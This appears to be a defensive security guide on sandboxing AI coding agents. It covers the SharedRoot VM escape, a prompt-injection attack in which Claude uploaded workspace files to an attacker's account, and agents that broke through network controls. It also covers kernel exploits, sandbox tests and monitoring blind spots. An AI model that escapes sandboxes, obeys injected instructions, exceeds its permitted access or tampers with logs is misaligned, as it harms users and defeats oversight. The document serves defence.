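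The researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message. The agent used a known flaw in the guest's Linux kernel to become root in the guest. It could then read and change files across the Mac, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, without a permission prompt. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that the agent had the same access as the logged-in Mac user. SharedRoot was therefore a full sandbox escape, but it didn't make the agent root on the Mac.

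The boundary between an ordinary account and root failed inside the guest. The agent didn't have to break Apple's hypervisor, which already gave guest root access to the whole disk. An attacker who becomes root in a virtual machine normally has to find a second flaw to reach the host, but here the developer's files were only as safe as the guest's kernel. Separating the two kernels still protected the Mac's own kernel and system libraries, but it did little to protect the files an attacker would most want.

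According to SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026), the SharedRoot attack required local mode, an unpatched guest kernel, access to the vulnerable part of that kernel, and the writable mount, which was the most important condition. The researchers tested only macOS and didn't establish whether Windows was affected. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had run local sessions, which exposed them to the attack, but SOCRadar found no confirmed case of attackers using it.

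Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and didn't issue a fix for the local version. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026) explains that Anthropic didn't regard SharedRoot as a vulnerability in Cowork because it relied on a flaw in Linux, and that adopting the Linux fix would resolve it. According to SOCRadar, the company treated the researchers' other recommendations as additional layers of defence.

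A patched guest kernel would stop this particular attack, as Anthropic said, but the next attacker to become root in the guest could still use the mount. Oren Yomtov, the principal security researcher at Accomplish AI, argued that a product in this position is always "structurally one bug behind". OpenAI's October run supports his argument, since it found 948 ways to become root on the latest Linux kernel. Anthropic's account of Cowork also distinguishes protections that survive guest root from those that don't, and limits on access to the host's disk should have been among those that do.

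Accomplish AI recommended sharing only the folders that the user had connected, or at least making the mount read-only. Sharing fewer folders is much better, because a read-only mount of the whole disk would still let the agent copy every key on it. A broad mount does make it easy to add a folder during a session. SideKernel instead brings in individual files after the user approves each request, which is slower but keeps the rest of the disk out of the guest.

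Two other reports about Cowork describe attacks from the host on the virtual machine. Rapid7 describes a flaw in several macOS versions, which started the virtual machine without checking whether anyone had altered its disk image. A program running as the Mac's user could change the image and have its code run in every later session. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Armadin became root in the Windows version's virtual machine and removed its network limits. Anthropic replied that this didn't qualify as a security issue because the attacker must already be running code on the host.

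That reply is reasonable for Cowork alone, since such an attacker can already read the user's files. The issue matters more on a computer that also runs an unsandboxed coding agent. A malicious package that the agent installs could hide in the virtual machine, because security software on the host can't inspect what's inside.

### The move to the cloud

After SharedRoot, Cowork began running its sessions in the cloud by default. This removes the route to the Mac's disk for those sessions, but The Hacker News reported in July that people who chose local mode were still exposed. Anthropic now limits local sessions to existing desktop installations, according to its *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. On the Pro and Max plans, local sessions cover only tasks that began on the device before 6 October 2026.

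Each cloud session gets a sandbox that Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The sandbox can't reach private network addresses, and a proxy outside it limits which sites it can contact, so an agent that becomes root inside the sandbox still can't control those limits. The sandbox holds only tokens that expire within hours. In local sessions, the virtual machine filters its own network traffic, and an attacker who gains root inside it may be able to change the filtering.

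The cloud version still connects to the user's computer. If the agent needs a local file, it sends a request through Anthropic's desktop app, which allows access only to folders the user has connected and works only while the app is online. The app now keeps the agent away from other files, so a mistake in its checks could have consequences similar to SharedRoot's. Any local file the agent opens also goes to Anthropic's servers, which some employers may not allow.

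Limiting network access doesn't necessarily stop data from leaving, as an earlier attack on Cowork showed. The product had to contact Anthropic's servers, so its proxy allowed traffic to them. A malicious file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and an access key belonging to the attacker. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting any request that didn't carry the session's own token. The attack needed neither root nor a sandbox escape, and it would have worked just as well on a spare computer with the same network rule. SideKernel's network switch makes an exception for the same servers, so it needs a similar check.

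### What a spare computer leaves exposed

A spare computer shares no kernel, memory, hypervisor or disk with the developer's laptop, so an agent that becomes root on it doesn't directly gain any privileges on the laptop. This is the strongest of the arrangements against local privilege escalation, and it doesn't require the developer to trust a cloud provider.

The main weakness of a spare computer is the credentials the developer puts on it. The agent usually needs access to a Git account to download and submit code, and it may need keys for a database or cloud service. If the developer copies all the laptop's keys to the spare computer, a hijacked agent can take them without access to the laptop. A token that works for only one project and expires soon limits the loss on any machine.

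A spare computer on the same home or office network as the laptop can usually reach the laptop, the router, printers and shared drives. An agent with root on the spare computer could attack any of them over the network, so the laptop's firewall becomes important. Putting the spare computer on a guest network that blocks traffic between devices removes most of this access.

A separate machine protects its owner's files, but other people's systems may also be at risk, and only limits on outgoing traffic protect those. Prasakis cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got through several layers of network controls, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents weren't running on anyone's personal laptop.

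A compromised spare computer can also be harder to clean than a virtual machine. Anthropic's cloud sandboxes disappear after each session, and a developer can delete a microVM in seconds, but anything an attacker installs as root on a spare computer stays there until someone erases the machine. An old laptop that no longer receives updates is a particularly poor choice, because the agent could use a published exploit to become root and keep control of the laptop through every later project.

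Finally, the developer has to bring the agent's code back to the laptop, and testing it there runs it with the developer's own rights. The developer can avoid this by running the tests on the spare computer until they have reviewed the changes.

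## Setting up, testing and maintaining the boundary

A developer can choose among these arrangements by asking whether the agent will read material from strangers, whether it will run unattended, and what the machine holds. Each answer sets a minimum level of isolation, and the developer should use the strictest of the three.

Almost every project includes third-party packages, so the choice of boundary depends on how familiar the code is. An OS-level sandbox on an up-to-date kernel is a reasonable minimum for a project whose list of packages rarely changes. An agent that installs unfamiliar packages or runs code from unknown repositories needs a separate kernel, because that code may contain a kernel exploit.

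When an agent runs unattended, nobody can notice a mistake or refuse a request, so the boundary has to enclose the whole agent. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which covers only shell commands, isn't enough for unattended runs. Anthropic insists on a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox software when the user has turned off permission prompts. It doesn't insist on one in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions, but it estimates that the classifier misses about 17% of overeager actions, so a developer should use an outer boundary there too.

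To answer the third question, a developer should count everything that root could reach, including files that a sandbox hides. A sandbox that shares the host's kernel keeps a production key secret only as long as nothing becomes root on the host. If a leak of the key would be unacceptable, the developer should run the agent under a separate kernel or keep the key on another machine.

A separate kernel adds more setup work than slowdown. Anthropic notes that Firecracker can start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. gVisor barely slows pure computation, but it can slow work that constantly opens and closes files by a factor of 10 to 200, which would be noticeable in a large build.

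### Three cases

| | Hobby project | Company laptop with production credentials | Review of unknown repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material from strangers | A few familiar packages | Packages, bug reports and web pages | Everything |
| Unattended? | No | Sometimes | Often |
| What the machine holds | Personal files and a few keys | Keys to systems that customers depend on | Nothing of value, if the developer prepares it |
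| Arrangement | OS-level sandbox with the home directory hidden | Virtual machine without the production credentials | Disposable virtual machine or cloud session |

The hobby project's main dangers are a deleted folder and a stolen key, and an OS-level sandbox can prevent both. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three mandatory controls: limits on network access, no writing outside the project, and no changes to configuration files anywhere. The sandboxes from OpenAI and Anthropic provide most of this once the developer turns them on and checks the settings. NVIDIA also recommends a separate kernel but doesn't require one, and those priorities make sense for this developer.

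On the company laptop, keeping production credentials away from the agent matters more than the choice of sandbox. After the phishing exercise in which Claude stole an employee's cloud credentials, Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic could have stopped the theft. Running the agent in a virtual machine that never receives the credentials provides the limit on files. It also keeps a kernel exploit from reaching the laptop, where the credentials remain. If the agent needs data from a production database, the company can give it a temporary read-only account.

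Reviewing unknown repositories means running code that someone may have written to attack the reviewer, so a developer doing this should treat NVIDIA's recommendation of a separate kernel as a requirement. The developer can create a virtual machine for each repository, keep all personal and company credentials out of it, and delete it after the review, so that a malicious repository can't affect the next one. The developer should also read the code inside the virtual machine, because opening it on the host in an editor that runs project settings would undo much of this protection.

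### The order of work

The developer should first close the standing routes to root, which are passwordless sudo, access to the Docker socket, and directories that the agent can change and root runs code from. If the sandbox leaves any of these open, the agent could use it to get around the sandbox. The developer should also shorten the list of commands that may run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that if an exception covers a language interpreter, the agent can write a script in the project folder and run it with the developer's full access.

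The next things to protect are credentials, which usually include private keys, package registry tokens, Git's saved passwords, login files for Docker, Kubernetes and cloud services, and any secrets in the project's settings files. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so its sandbox protects only the ones the user lists. Its file-reading tool needs a separate permission rule for the same files.

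An agent often needs to use a credential but doesn't need to see it. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder, which a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real value in requests to approved servers. This depends on an experimental feature that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. Placeholders for credentials in files work only on Linux and in the Linux environment on Windows. On a Mac, the sandbox blocks the whole file. If the user describes the secret's format incorrectly and the proxy finds no match, the default setting on Linux leaves the real file readable. Blocking the file is therefore safer when the agent can work without it.

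Any credential the agent receives should expire soon and cover a single project. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* also advises revoking it as soon as the task ends. The company's testers found tokens in Git repositories, command histories and environment variables. They also persuaded agents to reveal secrets in conversation, even where network limits stopped the testers from sending data out directly. Those agents answered colleagues through company chat, so the result applies less directly to a private laptop. However, a hijacked agent could also write a secret into code that the developer later publishes.

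After securing the credentials, the developer can share only the project folder. Sharing a parent folder that holds several projects gives the agent access to all of them. If the task is to explain or review code, the developer can share the folder read-only. For other work, an overlay stores the agent's changes in a separate layer, so the developer can inspect them before applying or discarding them.

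Network access should be blocked by default, with exceptions for the servers the task needs. According to Anthropic, each exception lets the agent do everything the permitted server allows, which for a code-hosting site may include uploading to a stranger's account. NVIDIA's testers found that strict limits forced them to work entirely through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. NVIDIA also recommends allowing packages only from checked registries and blocking installation from arbitrary addresses. These rules would have stopped some of NVIDIA's test attacks, but not the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through npm itself.

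Codex's cloud version separates installation from the agent's work. OpenAI allows network access while a setup script installs packages, then removes the environment's secrets and by default takes the agent offline. A developer can copy this pattern in a virtual machine, but should install packages before adding any secrets, because a malicious installation script could otherwise run while both the secrets and the network are available.

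NVIDIA recommends that a person approve an exception every time it arises, because an attacker can reuse a saved approval. That advice conflicts with the evidence that people reject fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulate. Developers can reduce the conflict by listing routine servers and folders in advance, so that prompts are rare enough to get proper attention.

The developer then has to configure the agent to stop if its sandbox is missing. In Claude Code, this means turning on the setting that makes the program exit if the sandbox can't start and the strict setting that prevents retries outside the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn those retries back on even if the user had disabled them, so an older version can weaken a careful setup. Anthropic's standalone sandbox software refuses to start if its settings file is invalid, but starts if the default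 file is missing. In that case, it blocks network access and most file writes but doesn't apply the developer's own rules, such as a ban on reading a credentials folder.

Finally, the developer should review the agent's changes before any program on the host acts on them. The riskiest changes are to editor settings, build scripts, package lists, Git hooks and the instruction files that agents read at startup. Git's ordinary list of changes leaves out its own hooks and any files the project tells it to ignore, so the developer has to check those separately. On Linux, Anthropic's standalone software sets its list of protected project files at startup, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent downloads later.

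### Harmless tests

A developer can test most of these settings without attacking anything. The decoy in the table is a file of invented text in the same folder as the real credentials.

| What the agent tries | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Read the decoy credential file | An error, or a missing or empty file |
| Create a file in the home directory, outside the project | An error, or no new file on the host |
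| Create a file in a system directory | An error; in a virtual machine it may succeed, but no file appears on the host |
| Contact a harmless web address that isn't on the list, then one that is | The first attempt fails and the second works |
| Read its own no_new_privs status on Linux | 1, meaning that setuid programs can't raise its rights |
| Look for the host's Docker socket | Missing or blocked |
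| Start work while a program the sandbox needs is unavailable | The agent refuses to start |

In Claude Code, the agent has to run these tests, because commands that a user types at the prompt usually run outside the sandbox. If the agent offers to retry a failed test without the sandbox, the user should decline. Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox, so the user can run the tests without going through the model.

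A failed write to the developer's home directory is better evidence that the sandbox is on than a failed write to a system program. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lists system programs among the files that a sandboxed command can't change, but the kernel's normal permissions would also stop an unsandboxed agent from changing them. The decoy test should cover both a shell command and the agent's file-reading tool. Claude Code would fail it with its default settings, which let commands read credential files.

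claude-sandbox's *Verification checks* describes 18 ready-made tests for a bubblewrap setup, including whether the agent has any Linux capabilities and whether it can see the editor's sockets. A failed test produces an error that an automated build can detect. If all 18 pass, the tool has the model invent ten ways to break out. This step should run on a disposable machine, because agents in SandboxEscapeBench often crashed the system they were trying to escape.

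ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* reports which resources on the machine a sandboxed program can reach. Its quick mode skips some folders, so it may miss a socket. The tool also doesn't defend against an agent that rewrites the report before the user sees it. Any test whose result comes only from the agent has the same weakness, so a developer should confirm what they can from outside the sandbox, by checking for the new file on the host or the blocked request in the proxy's log.

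Passing every test shows that the sandbox enforces the rules the developer thought to check, but the kernel or hypervisor may still have flaws. For example, a sandbox on a kernel with Copy Fail could pass every test in the table, because the tests try forbidden actions directly, while exploiting Copy Fail required only permission to read a file. The results also depend on which account runs the tests. In SharedRoot, only the guest's root account could access the Mac's disk, so a test from the agent's ordinary account would have passed. In a virtual machine, the developer should repeat the file and network tests as the guest's root user, and in any sandbox should rerun all the tests after every change to the settings, the agent or the operating system.

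### CVE-2026-53264 and the delay before a patch

An OS-level sandbox relies on the host's kernel to enforce its rules, so patching that kernel is part of maintaining the sandbox. CVE-2026-53264, a flaw in the Linux traffic-control code that decides when and how the kernel sends network packets, shows how long a careful developer may have to wait for a patch. One operation could free memory while another was still using it, and a program that timed the two correctly could become root.

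According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker using the published exploit needs an ordinary account, permission to create user namespaces, two optional kernel components, and a version of the exploit built for the target's particular kernel. An agent on a laptop already has the account. As with the first Dirty Frag flaw, the namespace provides the network-administration rights that the attack needs.

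A developer's laptop may be vulnerable even if they have never used traffic control. *Mitigating CVE-2026-53264* (Van Der Wal, 2026) explains that, on the systems examined, the kernel automatically loads the optional components the first time a program requests them.

The fix entered the main version of Linux on 1 June 2026. On 27 July, Lee Jia Jie of the security company STAR Labs published an analysis and working exploit code. By then, only some distributions had delivered the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* reports that Lee, who had never worked on the Linux kernel before, found the flaw with AI assistance during an internship. The exploit succeeded in all ten of Lee's test runs on a laptop with CentOS Stream 9, taking 9 to 111 seconds.

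| Distribution | Status |
|---|---|
| Debian, 28 July | Fixed kernels available for supported stable releases |
| Ubuntu, 28 July | Several maintained kernels still vulnerable |
| SUSE, 28 July | Fix pending for several products |
| CIQ's commercial versions of Rocky Linux, 30 July | Fix pending for most affected versions |

A developer on one of the vulnerable Ubuntu kernels could have installed every update on the day it appeared and still been exposed for 57 days after the fix became public. For almost all of that time nobody had published an exploit, but anyone could read the fix and work out what it repaired. Lee and another researcher, Kyle Zeng, had found the flaw independently, so others may have found it too. The Hacker News found no official report of attacks by 28 July.

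Severity scores wouldn't have clearly shown the developer how urgent the update was. The Linux developers' record rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53264* (2026) rates it 7.0 and classes it as moderate, while SUSE rates it 5.5 because SUSE counts only the risk of a crash. A developer who installs only the updates with the highest scores might have postponed this one, even though the flaw could give an agent's account root access.

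The distribution's security page is the best place to check whether a laptop is safe, because distributions often add a fix without moving to a newer kernel version. Debian's *CVE-2026-53264* lists the kernel in Debian 11's main archive as vulnerable and the one in its security archive as fixed, so a Debian 11 user who had never enabled security updates would have stayed exposed. A newly installed kernel takes effect only after the computer restarts. OSV's *CVE-2026-53264* (2026), last modified on 28 October, links to 12 security advisories from Red Hat and two from Rocky Linux, which suggests that fixes had reached both by then.

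Provos (2026), in *The Day After the Zero-Days*, argues that faster patching can't keep up with AI-driven discovery of flaws and that systems should instead make whole classes of flaw irrelevant. The Ubuntu user's position supports the first claim, since there was no patch to install. A virtual machine partly achieves what the second calls for, because the exploit would have given an agent root only in the guest. But the guest's kernel, the hypervisor and the agent's own software all still need updates. NVIDIA suggests rebuilding a virtual machine about once a week, which also removes old secrets and downloaded code. The rebuild needs to start from an updated image, or the old kernel will come back with it.

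### Temporary measures and their side effects

Until a patch is available, a developer can sometimes block the vulnerable code. For CVE-2026-53264, Van Der Wal recommends stopping the kernel from loading two optional components. One is flower, the only packet classifier that lets the two operations overlap, so blocking it prevents the race condition. Blocking the other only disables something the published exploit happens to use.

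The new rule doesn't affect a component the kernel has already loaded, so the developer has to restart the computer or unload the component by hand. Blocking flower can also break some virtual networking and traffic-shaping software. Most developers' laptops probably don't depend on either, but a company should test the change on one machine before applying it to the rest.

Disabling user namespaces altogether would stop the published attack and some future ones. But it would also break rootless Podman and could prevent bubblewrap from building the agent's sandbox, so blocking flower is the better choice for someone running an agent. If neither measure is practical, the developer can move the agent to a virtual machine or keep it away from unfamiliar code until the patch arrives.

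### Monitoring

Companies often install security software that watches laptops for suspicious programs, but this software can't monitor an agent inside a virtual machine. When corporate security teams evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why, it explained that their software could detect only the hypervisor, which appears as a single opaque process. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

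This is a drawback, but it doesn't justify returning the agent to the host, where monitoring software might raise an alert only after the agent had read the credentials. A company can install monitoring software inside the guest and record network traffic outside it. The outside record is more trustworthy, because an agent that becomes root in the guest can alter anything stored there. For the same reason, the guest should send its logs to another machine as it writes them.

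Ordinary security logs record what happened, such as a program starting or a file changing, but not why. OpenAI (2026) combines them with Codex's own logs, which can include the user's request, approvals, tool results and the network connections that the sandbox blocked. When an alert arrives, a separate AI system reads these logs and helps the security team tell an attack from expected behaviour or an honest mistake. The logs may contain source code and passwords, so they need protection.

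A developer without a security team can still look for warning signs such as repeated attempts to reach blocked addresses, requests to leave the sandbox that are unrelated to the task, unexplained use of sudo, and kernel crashes. Logs won't reveal every theft. Anthropic notes that if a hijacked agent sends data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### After suspected escalation

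If an agent may have become root on the host, the developer should immediately disconnect the computer from every network, including Wi-Fi and any phone connection. On a company laptop, the developer should then call the security team before restarting, because attacks such as Copy Fail change only the kernel's memory and a restart can destroy the evidence. A developer working alone, with nobody to examine the machine, can switch it off.

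The developer then has to replace credentials from a different computer, because anything running as root on the old one could record the new passwords as they are typed. Email and password-manager accounts come first, since someone who controls them can reset the others. Git, cloud services and package registries follow. Changing a password may leave existing logins active, so the developer should also end all sessions and revoke old tokens and SSH keys. The developer should do this for every credential the machine held, even if there is no sign that anyone copied it.

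Inspecting the laptop may confirm an attack, but it can't establish that the laptop is clean, because a program with root's rights can edit the logs and alter the inspection tools. Records kept by cloud services and code-hosting sites are more useful, because root on the laptop can't change them. They may show logins from unfamiliar places, new access keys, or packages published in the developer's name. The developer has to withdraw any such packages and warn their users.

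The safest way to recover is to erase the disk and reinstall the operating system from a copy made on another computer. The developer can restore documents from a backup that predates the incident, but should reinstall programs from their original sources and rewrite shell and editor settings from scratch. They should also check the remote repository's recent changes, then clone projects from it rather than reuse the old project folder, which may contain a hook or editor task that would run the attacker's code again.

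If the agent became root only inside a virtual machine, the developer can usually delete the virtual machine and keep the host. The developer still has to replace any credentials the guest could reach and review the shared folder before opening it. If the guest's root account had access to the host's disk, as in SharedRoot, or the hypervisor had a known flaw, the developer has to treat the host as compromised too.
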